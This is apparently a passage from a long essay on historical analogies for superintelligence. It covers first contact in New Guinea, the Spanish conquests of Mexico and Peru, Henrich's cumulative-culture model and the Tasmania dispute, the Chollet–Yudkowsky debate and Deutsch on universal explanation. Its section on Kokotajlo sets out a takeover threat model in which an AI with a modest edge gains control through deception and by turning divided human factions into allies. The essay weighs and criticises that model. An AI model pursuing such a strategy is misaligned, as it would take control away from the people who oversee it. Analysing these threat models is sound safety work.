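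The pace of change also varied from valley to valley. *A Measure of Violence* describes the Ankave, who live twelve minutes by helicopter, or a day and a half on foot, from a settlement with computers, shops and coffee buyers. Forty years after first contact, they still initiated their young men, kept their food taboos and feared invisible cannibal witches.

### Diamond's airport

The best-known picture of the whole change is the opening scene of Diamond's *The World Until Yesterday*, set at Port Moresby airport early on 30 April 2006. In the extract published by Penguin Random House, Diamond stands in a queue and compares the crowd with photographs of Highlanders from 1931, the date he gives for first contact. The people in the photographs had no writing, metal, money, schools or central government. In 2006 New Guineans are working at the computers and flying the aeroplanes. A young man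 in a pilot's uniform tells Diamond that he is taking his grandfather on the old man's first flight, and the grandfather looks nearly as bewildered as the people in the photographs.

Diamond finds the less visible differences more telling. In 1931 nobody born in Goroka had been to Wapenamanda, 107 miles to the west, and anyone who set out would probably have been killed within ten miles. In 2006 the airport was full of strangers who spoke dozens of languages, and nobody was fighting. There were more old people than a Highland village would have had, and more fat people, with the diabetes and heart disease that accompany obesity. Like the Stone Age visitor, the grandfather could see the aeroplane but not the courts and police that made it safe to queue.

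Diamond concludes that Highlanders went through changes in 75 years that took thousands of years in much of the rest of the world. The airport scene makes this vivid, but the people one meets in an airport are the ones who have changed most, and villagers who could not afford a ticket were at home. The book is also hard to check. *Anthropology, Footnoted*, published in The Appendix by an anthropologist who worked in the same highlands, criticizes it for having so few notes.

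The comparison of 75 years with thousands also needs care, because people elsewhere had to invent writing, smelting and the aeroplane, while the Highlanders learned to use them from people who already knew how. They could draw on other societies' cumulative culture, the knowledge that grows as each generation adds to the last. Japan had shown on a much larger scale that a country can industrialise faster by borrowing. The pilot could fly an aeroplane that no factory in Papua New Guinea could have built. His career is good evidence of how fast people can absorb an existing technology, but weak evidence of how fast anyone can create a new one. A superintelligence would have to create new technology itself, since nobody more advanced could teach it.

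### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Control of a country can change much faster than its way of life. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest, and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. The inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs, and returned the next year with tens of thousands of local troops. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, less than two and a half years after the landing.

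Francisco Pizarro needed even less time in Peru. He marched inland in 1532 with 168 men. On 16 November he seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the square at Cajamarca, from the middle of an escort of several thousand. He collected a huge ransom, had Atahualpa killed anyway, and entered the capital, Cuzco, a year after the capture.

In *Yali's Question*, the prologue to his earlier book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond counts the Aztecs and Incas among the peoples who still used stone tools in 1500, and says that empires with steel weapons could conquer or exterminate those who fought with stone and wood. He is roughly right about the weapons, since Aztec swords had edges of volcanic glass, which cut flesh very well but shattered on steel armour. But both peoples worked metal, the Incas made bronze tools, and Tenochtitlan was larger than any city in Spain. Although the Aztecs and Incas faced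 a far smaller technological gap than Ishi did, the political consequences were far larger.

Besides their steel weapons, the Spanish had a great deal of help from disease and civil war. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor, who died within about three months of taking power. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, before any Spaniard arrived. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, and Atahualpa had only just won it when he met Pizarro, who took him prisoner. His brother's supporters welcomed his capture.

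The local allies also had their own aims. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, treats the empire's fall as a case of defection, in which cities that paid tribute to the Aztecs or feared them changed sides when they saw a chance. He warns that the Spanish accounts present the war as just and make the native population look childlike. But the Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas described the massacres at length in his account of 1542, which Winter discusses in *Conquest*. Still, most of what we know about how a few hundred men brought down an empire comes from those men, who were asking their king for rewards and had no reason to give the Tlaxcalans much credit.

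### Kokotajlo's precedents for takeover

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has drawn most heavily on these cases. His 2020 blog post for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, adds a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque. Between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand Europeans, Afonso took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade.

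Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple model in which one party can take over the world only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. To reach that point, it must either start out very strong, as a great power would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while, as an AI might if an intelligence explosion happened in a single place. Under this model, a takeover is unlikely if AI progress is spread widely, because neither condition holds.

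The conquistadors met neither condition. They were a tiny force, and Spain and Portugal were not outgrowing the rest of the world by enough to matter within two years. They had somewhat better weapons, more experience of dealing with foreign peoples, and a willingness to deceive. Kokotajlo infers that a moderate advantage in technology and strategy can be enough to take control, so an AI might do so well before it was stronger than humanity as a whole. The conquests also show that change can be fast even when the gap is fairly small.

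Kokotajlo begins the post by admitting that he is not a historian and had not looked into the cases in detail. Before reading further, he wrote down what he expected to find, which few people who use historical analogies do. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* he guessed that guns had mattered little and ranked steel armour first, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave himself only a 20 per cent chance of having the order exactly right. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

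If the epidemics and allies that historians describe were the main reasons the conquests succeeded, the conquests are poor evidence of what a small advantage in technology and cunning can do. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, so it cannot be necessary. That is true, but Afonso's conquests were much smaller and did not include an empire. He held fortified harbours that ships' cannon could defend, and he did not govern the countries behind them. He failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

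His answer about allies is better. He accepts the point and puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent, but he thinks this shows how quickly a small group can turn other people's quarrels into an army. The Spaniards ended up with nearly all the power even though the Tlaxcalans supplied nearly all the soldiers. An AI with little physical strength of its own could try the same thing, since many people want help against their enemies. But this makes the conquests evidence about divided opponents. They would be much weaker evidence about an AI that faced people who had agreed in advance not to bargain with it.

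Another weakness is that Kokotajlo picked three commanders who won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched some 300 men inland with much the same steel, horses and hopes, but only four of them came back. Pizarro also turned back from two earlier expeditions down the Pacific coast. Barnett's warning about incomplete reference classes applies here, though the three successes do show that such a takeover is possible.

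Some critics also doubt that the Spaniards had conquered Mexico by 1521 and Peru by 1533. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572. In central Mexico, villages went on growing maize under their own local nobles and keeping records in Nahuatl, the Aztec language, for generations. Kokotajlo replied by pointing to the forced labour in the silver mines of Potosí and the destruction of the temples, and asked in what meaningful sense this was not conquest. Both sides have a point, because the Spaniards took control of the highest offices and the flow of silver within two or three years, but much of ordinary life changed over a century or more.

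All these cases are a limited guide to superintelligence because both sides had the same kind of mind. The Highlanders could test whether the strangers were human because they knew what humans were like. Malintzin, a Nahua woman, could interpret for Cortés and learn Spanish within a year or so because Spanish is a human language. The losing side could also learn from the winners. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cuzco. Four years earlier his people had never seen a horse. Now Manco rode one into battle with a lance, and some of his men carried captured Spanish swords. He lost the war, but he could use the Spaniards' horses and weapons against them because humans had trained the horses and made the weapons for human use.

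## Accumulated knowledge and individual intelligence

Manco Inca and the Spaniards had the same kind of mind, and so do the Stone Age visitor and the people in Times Square. If intelligence didn't make the difference between her world and theirs, we have to ask what did, and whether a superintelligence would have it.

### The visitor's daughter

Skulls from twenty thousand years ago held brains as large as ours or slightly larger, and had much the same rounded shape. People of that time sewed clothes with bone needles and painted animals on cave walls. Living people are better evidence of Stone Age abilities, because we can see what they learn. The ancestors of New Guineans and Europeans had largely separated by about fifty thousand years ago, yet the young man in Diamond's airport scene became a pilot. The two populations may have developed the abilities needed to fly a plane separately,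 but a far simpler explanation is that people had them before the populations separated.

Some doubt remains because a skull preserves the size and shape of a brain but not its wiring, and because evolution did not stop when people took up farming. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread only within the last ten thousand years. Geneticists still disagree about whether natural selection also affected human thinking over that period.

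If the visitor arrived with a three-month-old daughter and a family in Queens adopted the child, we should expect her to grow up a New Yorker. She would speak English like her classmates and learn to read at about six, and at thirty she might be programming the screens that had baffled her mother. She would probably have trouble digesting milk, as most adults in the world do. Her mother would also learn a good deal, as Ishi did, but might never read with ease. Heredity can't explain the difference, since the daughter got her genes from her mother. The daughter was young enough when she arrived to learn what people in the city could teach her.

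People's innate abilities, then, have stayed roughly constant, but their scores on intelligence tests change with upbringing. Scores rose by around three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. The visitor might do badly on such a test, while her daughter, raised in the modern world, might do about as well as her classmates.

### How knowledge builds up

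The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the difference between the two worlds to cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a broadly sympathetic review of his book *The Secret of Our Success*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) explain his view that people can live almost anywhere and dominate most other creatures because of the products of this process, not because individuals are especially smart.

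Accumulating knowledge starts with faithful copying. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how people in Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow. The work took fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools were used only to make arrows. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow, and hardly anyone could have worked out the whole procedure alone. A learner did better to copy a good arrow-maker, even if he didn't know the reason for every step.

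Most copies of an arrow turn out a little worse than the original. Occasionally, a lucky mistake or an experiment produces an arrow that flies better, and other people notice and copy that one instead. Henrich thinks this process accounts for much of the improvement in technology. The people who benefit don't need to understand why the new arrow is better.

Population size and contact between people matter because improvements are rare. A larger group of arrow-makers will come up with improvements more often, provided the makers see one another's work. It is also less likely to lose a skill because the last person who has mastered it dies.

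Writing then lets people learn from others who are far away or dead. The economist Brad DeLong, in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, treats it as a form of collective memory, but adds that it made little difference for its first several thousand years. Few people could read, and much of what scribes wrote was bookkeeping. Writing's large effects came later, with science and industry. DeLong concludes that humanity as a whole is already a superintelligence. The term usually refers to a single agent, but the visitor to Times Square is looking at the collective kind DeLong describes.

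Cumulative culture is much older than our species. DeLong quotes Henrich on Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel where people 750,000 years ago controlled fire, caught at least nine kinds of fish and made tools from stone slabs carried from a distant quarry. Henrich thinks culture and genes shaped each other over all that time, so inborn intelligence was not constant over the whole Stone Age, but the comparison with the visitor covers only the last twenty thousand years.

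### Henrich's model of Tasmania

If knowledge depends on the number of people who share it, a group that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours should forget things even if its members are as clever as before. Henrich (2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania.

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the land bridge and left them on an island 200 kilometres from the mainland. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

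Archaeology suggests that the Tasmanians lost technology they once had. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from the island's sites at about the same time, and Europeans reported that the Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Henrich mentions a rival explanation, that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but replies that it would be just as puzzling if people on a coast so rich in fish had never learned to catch them.

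His model follows one skill, such as making nets, from generation to generation. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, and most of them fall short. The average level of skill then changes by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *z* is skill, *α* is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, *β* is how widely the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The logarithm is there because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of a hundred, but not ten times better.

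Skill grows if the second term of the equation outweighs the first. This requires *N* to exceed *e* raised to the power (*α*/*β* − 0.577), so the smallest number of learners that can maintain a skill depends on the ratio of *α* to *β*. A high ratio means the skill is hard to copy. The changes in the table are multiples of *β* per generation.

| Ratio of *α* to *β* | Smallest pool that keeps the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
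|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

If the pool shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people keep improving at the skill in the top row but begin to lose the one in the middle row. An isolated population should therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping or even refining its easy ones. Henrich finds this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became smaller and finer over the period in which bone tools vanished. He puts the island's pool of learners at about 800, based on an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, by excluding children and old people and assuming that men and women practised different crafts.

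Henrich assumes inborn ability is the same in all human populations, so it can't explain the losses. He also rules out the climate, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived on a colder coast with similar food and had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger groups to the north.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians were weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and mining ochre, all of which is harder. The two sides also disagree about the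 boats. Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull, while Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes.

They also doubt that young people sought out the most skilled person to learn from. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. A group that has lost its best net-maker could also make up for the loss by spending more time practicing.

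Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper already accounted for learning from parents. If learners copy the most skilled person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Skills then grow or decay more slowly, but the smallest workable pool stays the same. The critics' result holds only if *p* is exactly zero, meaning nobody ever learns from a hunter better than his own father. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that Aka foragers in central Africa do learn from great hunters outside the family.

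Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared the effect of population with that of at least one other possible cause, and only two of them linked larger populations to more complex culture. One covered ten groups in Oceania, and the other covered 45 small food-producing societies. Four of the remaining six linked complexity only to environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues object that many of these studies counted the members of each group, although the theory is about everyone who shares information, including neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a group's members are much easier to count than its contacts are to measure. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* supports them on the importance of contact, with a simulation in which scattered camps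 could preserve complex skills through periods of low population if they exchanged knowledge often enough.

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports one in which they did not. Volunteers made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive rounds only when people saw one earlier participant's work, perhaps because comparing several planes overloaded their memory. Even then, the planes improved about as much as those of people who worked alone. An hour of making paper planes is a poor model of growing up among people who make nets, but the experiments that support Henrich have the same limitation.

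Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if "complexity" means how much a thing's parts depend on one another, rather than how hard the thing is to copy. Henrich and colleagues now say that little in their theory depends on Tasmania, and their critics' next paper was *Reply to Henrich et al.: the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*. Relying little on Tasmania is probably wise, because the record there is thin and most written descriptions come from the people who were colonizing the island.

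This leaves the link between population size and technology unproven. But neither side explains Tasmania by a difference in intelligence, which matters more for premise 2. The alternatives Vaesen and colleagues suggest are pressure on resources, specialisation and environmental risk, which are circumstances rather than properties of brains. *On the antiquity of language* applies Henrich's kind of explanation even to Neanderthals, who were about a tenth as numerous in Europe as the modern humans who replaced them. Their tools may have been simple more because their groups were small and scattered than because their minds were limited, though this explanation depends on the disputed link between population and technology.

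### The woman behind the curtain

A very knowledgeable person can be hard to distinguish from a very intelligent one. Tim Wu illustrated this with a thought experiment in a 2014 essay for The New Yorker. A scientist asks an educated man from 1914 to judge the intelligence of an ordinary woman who is using a smartphone behind a curtain. She recites any passage of Shakespeare or the Bible, does hard sums in seconds, speaks many languages with an odd accent, and describes almost any place on Earth as if she were looking down on it. When he asks how God can be both good and omnipotent, she gives an elaborate answer. He concludes that humanity has reached a new level of superintelligence.

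The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, writing in The New Atlantis, thinks the trick works only because the man asks convenient questions. The man might instead ask her to clarify her answer, remark that she has left out the most relevant passages in Aquinas, or say that the words "the Lord God omnipotent reigneth" ring hollow to him now that his son has died in the war. Jacobs expects her to be lost at that point unless she puts the phone down and answers as one human being to another, and then the man would learn nothing about her superintelligence. *The Reverse Turk*, a post on the blog Rough Type, compares her to the eighteenth-century chess automaton that had a human player hidden inside, except that in her case the human is in front and the machine is doing the work.

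Phones now run AI systems that can discuss Aquinas, correct themselves and say something tactful to a bereaved father, so Jacobs's objection is weaker than it was against a phone with a search engine. The man would need much longer to expose her, and he might never do it by asking for clarification.

A reader's comment under Jacobs's article has held up better. It points out that the woman's knowledge comes from other people, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, took the photographs and programmed the app. The commenter compares her to somebody in ancient Alexandria who walks to the market and asks Euclid about circles. We know more than people did in 1914 largely because we have more past to draw on. The point also holds for newer phones, whose AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

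The man from 1914 may confuse what the woman can look up with what she can work out, and the Stone Age visitor could make the same mistake about the sausage vendor. The vendor takes card payments and tells customers when it will rain, but he couldn't build the card reader or launch a weather satellite. Hardly anybody in Times Square could make more than a few of the things in it.

### Chollet's argument from surroundings

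A 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, takes this idea further. It argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and other people as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted child born ten thousand years ago never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges, so most of the child's ability went unused.

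Chollet argues that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world or solve its great outstanding problems, and in practice they don't. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain and a human body would achieve about as much as a clever person living today. Civilisation as a whole improves our ability to solve problems, and Chollet thinks it does so at a steady pace that better brains would not greatly change.

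The fullest answer is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky agrees that minds need an environment but denies that much follows from this. He argues that a mind may need some experience without needing decades of it. If an AI had to spend three days learning to use an octopus's body, for example, the delay would hardly matter.

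Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who responded to Chollet by naming three gifted people, von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky himself argues that human beings differ very little from one another compared with the range of minds that could exist. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and it can't have contained much new machinery. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population has each of them, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build anything complicated. Complex abilities are therefore common to the whole species, and we can learn little from the most gifted person alive about what a different kind of mind could do.

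Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Go players had built up knowledge over many centuries through books, schools and masters. The program used none of it and surpassed every human player in three days. So a single system can sometimes get far beyond what a civilisation has accumulated, and Yudkowsky asks why science should be different.

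Chollet is right that cumulative culture did more than individual talent to create the Times Square the visitor sees. But his claim about machines holds only if intelligence adds little once the surroundings are in place, and the record of human prodigies can't establish that, for the reason Yudkowsky gives. Yudkowsky's Go example also supports his argument less than he wants, because Go is a far simpler problem than science.

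### Two opposite inferences

People who agree that inborn intelligence hardly changed over the last twenty thousand years can still draw opposite conclusions about superintelligence.

Some infer that we can't learn from history what greater intelligence would do, because intelligence has stayed about the same since the visitor's time while population, tools and institutions have changed enormously. This holds only if inborn ability was nearly constant, which is likely, and if nothing else in the record shows the effect of a large increase in intelligence. The differences among living people are too small to show it. Humans and other apes differ by much more, but they differ in many ways at once, so the effect of intelligence is hard to isolate.

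Even if the inference is valid, it leaves the effect of greater intelligence unknown. It does not show that the effect would be small, so it does not support Chollet's stronger claim.

The opposite inference is that if minds like the visitor's could get from stone axes to Times Square, better minds should get further, or get there sooner. This follows only if limited intelligence was one of the things that held people back. Yudkowsky thinks it still holds them back. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but they got no new laboratories, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. That number is an illustration, not an estimate from data. It would be much smaller if progress were limited mainly by experiments or the money for them.

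There must also be a good deal of room for intelligence above the human level. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvement soon hardly matters. Towell accepts that intelligence is not a single number like height but thinks the rest of the comparison is mostly wrong. History can't settle this either, because every mind in it was human.

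A different argument for the same conclusion starts from how slowly people pass on what they know, and it doesn't require machines to be cleverer than people. Each child has to begin from nothing, whereas an engineer can copy a trained AI system in minutes with everything it has learned. The essayist Venkatesh Rao observes that a reader of his work gets only his conclusions and can't pool his experience with their own, because human traditions have to pass through one mind at a time. Machine learning can draw on the records of many lives at once. Rao suggests thinking of AI as stored time instead of superior intelligence. He calls the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who grew up training with computers, two hundred years old, though he admits he made the number up.

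Yudkowsky adds that people combine their efforts badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online and were led by four strong players. People exchange information slowly by speaking, and AI systems could exchange far more of it.

History is relevant evidence for this argument because people became much better at copying, storing and sharing knowledge while their brains stayed the same. Henrich's equation gives some idea of what further improvement might do, although he designed it for people learning crafts. Exact copying reduces *α* to zero, so a skill no longer decays, however few learners there are, but Henrich notes that *β* is then zero as well, so the skill never improves. Copies of one AI system that all make the same guesses would add little more than a single learner. Adding independent learners brings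 diminishing returns. If their number rises from a thousand to a million, the figure in the equation's brackets slightly less than doubles, from 7.5 to 14.4.

The argument therefore depends on AI systems being able to find new knowledge and check it about as quickly as they can copy it. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go, where the rules determine the winner and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. A program that designed arrows would still need someone to test the designs by shooting real arrows.

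## Unfamiliar things and things beyond understanding: humans compared with other apes

The visitor's baby daughter would probably grow up a New Yorker if a family in Queens adopted her, but a baby chimpanzee would not. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. Gua was ahead at first, eating with a spoon and obeying spoken requests sooner than he did. The Kelloggs stopped the experiment after nine months, when Gua still had not said a word and Donald had started copying her food barks.

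The visitor doesn't know what a traffic light is because nobody has told her, but somebody could explain it to her. A chimpanzee could learn to stop at a red lamp. Wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea already cross a busy road with some care, adult males going first and last. But as far as anyone can tell, no amount of training would teach a chimpanzee that officials chose red and could have chosen blue.

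Writers on superintelligence tend to describe us as being in the position of the Stone Age visitor, who could learn to understand Times Square, but then draw conclusions that hold only if we are like the chimpanzee, which never could. If a superintelligence only made the world unfamiliar, we could learn our way around it, perhaps with the machine as our teacher, but no teacher could help if the world were beyond our understanding. Human history has no example of such a world, so anyone who expects one has to argue from other species.

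### Mark Twain and the goldfish

In a 2012 interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge distinguished between things that are unfamiliar and things that are beyond understanding. He thought that if a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, Twain would come up to speed in a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but that nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. People didn't foresee some consequences of past inventions but could understand them afterwards, and Vinge expected that this would no longer be true once there were minds above the human level. In a 2008 conversation, which David Orban later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed more strongly than most people that we cannot see past the point when such minds appear.

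Twain, who died in 1910, is an easy case because he had a telephone in his house and lost a fortune on a typesetting machine. The Stone Age visitor would need far longer than two days, but she too could come to understand the modern world.

Vinge made an exception to his rule for people who raised their own intelligence along with the machines'. The new world would make sense to them, though not to anyone who stayed as they were. A friend in robotics accepted all of Vinge's predictions except that the future would be unintelligible. The friend thought it would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and intended to be one of those people.

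Tim Urban, who invented the time traveller from 1750, makes the same comparison with a closer relative. He writes that a chimpanzee can get used to people and skyscrapers but will never understand that people built the skyscrapers. To a chimpanzee, anything that big is part of nature. Urban pictures intelligence as a staircase, with the chimpanzee a little below us, and imagines a machine about as far above us. We could not understand what it did even if it tried to explain.

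Chimpanzees can't understand some things that are obvious to humans. This doesn't prove that anything is beyond human understanding, because we might be the first animals capable of understanding everything.

### Deutsch on universal explanation

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks we have reached that point. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans can explain anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critically examines this claim. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that a brain's capacity depends only on speed and memory, and that people can extend both with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper. In his view, an AI that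 could explain things would differ from a person only in these respects, so it might be much faster than we are, but it could know nothing that we could not learn.

The theory of computation gives this some support. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough memory and time. The requirements are so modest that a person with a pencil, a list of rules and endless paper meets them.

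In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already answered an argument of this kind from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. Someone who has tried and failed to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, could still simulate John von Neumann on an endless paper tape, one mark at a time, if they were immortal and never bored. The tape would contain von Neumann's understanding of linear algebra, but the person making the marks would understand no more than before. Yudkowsky thinks an immortal mouse could do the same. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion says that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic, but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

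This answer works against anyone who equates understanding with computing. Another contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that Deutsch seems to treat the two as separate, since he argues for universal explanation as a further claim. The reply is that he then has no strong reason to believe that further claim. If there were something no human could think of, no human could name it as a counterexample, just as a chimpanzee doesn't notice that it lacks quantum theory.

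Yudkowsky concedes that all the future technologies we can now imagine seem to need no more than human powers of abstraction, which favours Deutsch's view. He doesn't count this as strong evidence, and he is right not to, because we couldn't imagine a technology that was beyond our grasp.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether adults with very low literacy could explain quantum computing. In a national survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, total a bank deposit slip. If these adults could not explain quantum computing, then some humans are not universal explainers, and the rest may have limits too. But a literacy test measures schooling as well as ability, so a low score doesn't show what somebody could have learned.

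Even a mind that can in principle carry out any computation needs time to do it. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores limits on time and memory, and every real computer has those limits. An ordinary processor carries out a billion steps in a second. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to retrace them.

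Deutsch fairly replies that understanding something doesn't usually require retracing every step. We can understand why a kettle boils without following its molecules. But some results don't allow such shortcuts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, and they needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand why the checking proves the theorem, but nobody has the whole proof in their head. Much of what a superintelligence produced might be like this, clear in outline but too long to follow in detail. This would be a milder kind of incomprehension than the goldfish's, and the sausage vendor already lives with it when he uses his card reader.

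Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand in principle, but they could still fail to keep up in practice. If each year's technology took ten years to learn, people would fall further behind every year, even though a teacher could explain any single piece of it. They would be lost because of the pace of change, which the comparison with animals was supposed to help establish.

### Kelly on the single scale

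Kelly mainly objects to the staircase. He thinks intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that nobody has found a scale for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. By his account, a squirrel can remember the positions of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. He prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis in which all living species sit on the rim of a disc, each with the same three billion years of evolution behind it. On this view, an AI may be very strange to us, but calling it higher makes no sense.

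The chimpanzee supports him to some extent. In Kyoto, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could glance at scattered numerals for a fifth of a second and then touch their positions in order, and he did it better than university students. (People who practised for long enough later matched him.)

If Kelly is right, the steps on Urban's staircase can't be measured, so we can't infer from our lead over chimpanzees that a machine could have an equal lead over us. But one kind of mind can dominate another without being better at everything. Squirrels are better than people at finding acorns, but people decide whether to cut down the oak wood. A superintelligence, as usually defined, would be better than us at nearly every kind of thinking, and that definition makes sense whether intelligence has one scale or many.

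Kelly also says that no mind can excel at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. This argument is strong for a human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, but weaker for a data centre, which can house a separate system for each task and add more as needed.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the upper limit of intelligence is near the human level, because he knows of no reason why improvement should suddenly become much harder just above it. Our brains evolved for tasks like making bows and outwitting other people, and most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. These facts are poor evidence of how far a better mind could outdo us at physics, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first animal able to do physics at all were also the best possible at it.

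### Brain size and power

Yudkowsky uses the apes mainly to ask whether each improvement in a mind takes more effort than the last. If every step took ten times the effort of the one before, an AI trying to improve itself would soon stall. Evolution improved our ancestors' brains over millions of years, so the fossil record should contain some evidence. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six or seven million years ago.

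| Species | When it lived | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | about 400 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus* | about 4 to 2 million years ago | about 450 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | about 1.9 million to 100,000 years ago | about 950 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago to today | about 1,350 cm³ |

A human brain is therefore about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its gross anatomy is much the same. Yudkowsky, who rounds the figure up to four, concludes that going from apes to people did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works, because size can evolve quickly, and a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain would have appeared much sooner if it had been enough.

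The timing also suggests that gains in intelligence did not become steeply harder. Yudkowsky puts the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* at 1.8 million. If gains had become steeply harder, the later step should have taken longer. He acknowledges that he has picked three named fossils and can't show that the two steps were equal gains in intelligence. He answers that tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to improve at a steady or slightly rising rate.

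He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If our ancestors had already been doing as much thinking as was useful, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after switching to more efficient bulbs. Instead their brains grew, so the extra thinking must have been worth the extra energy.

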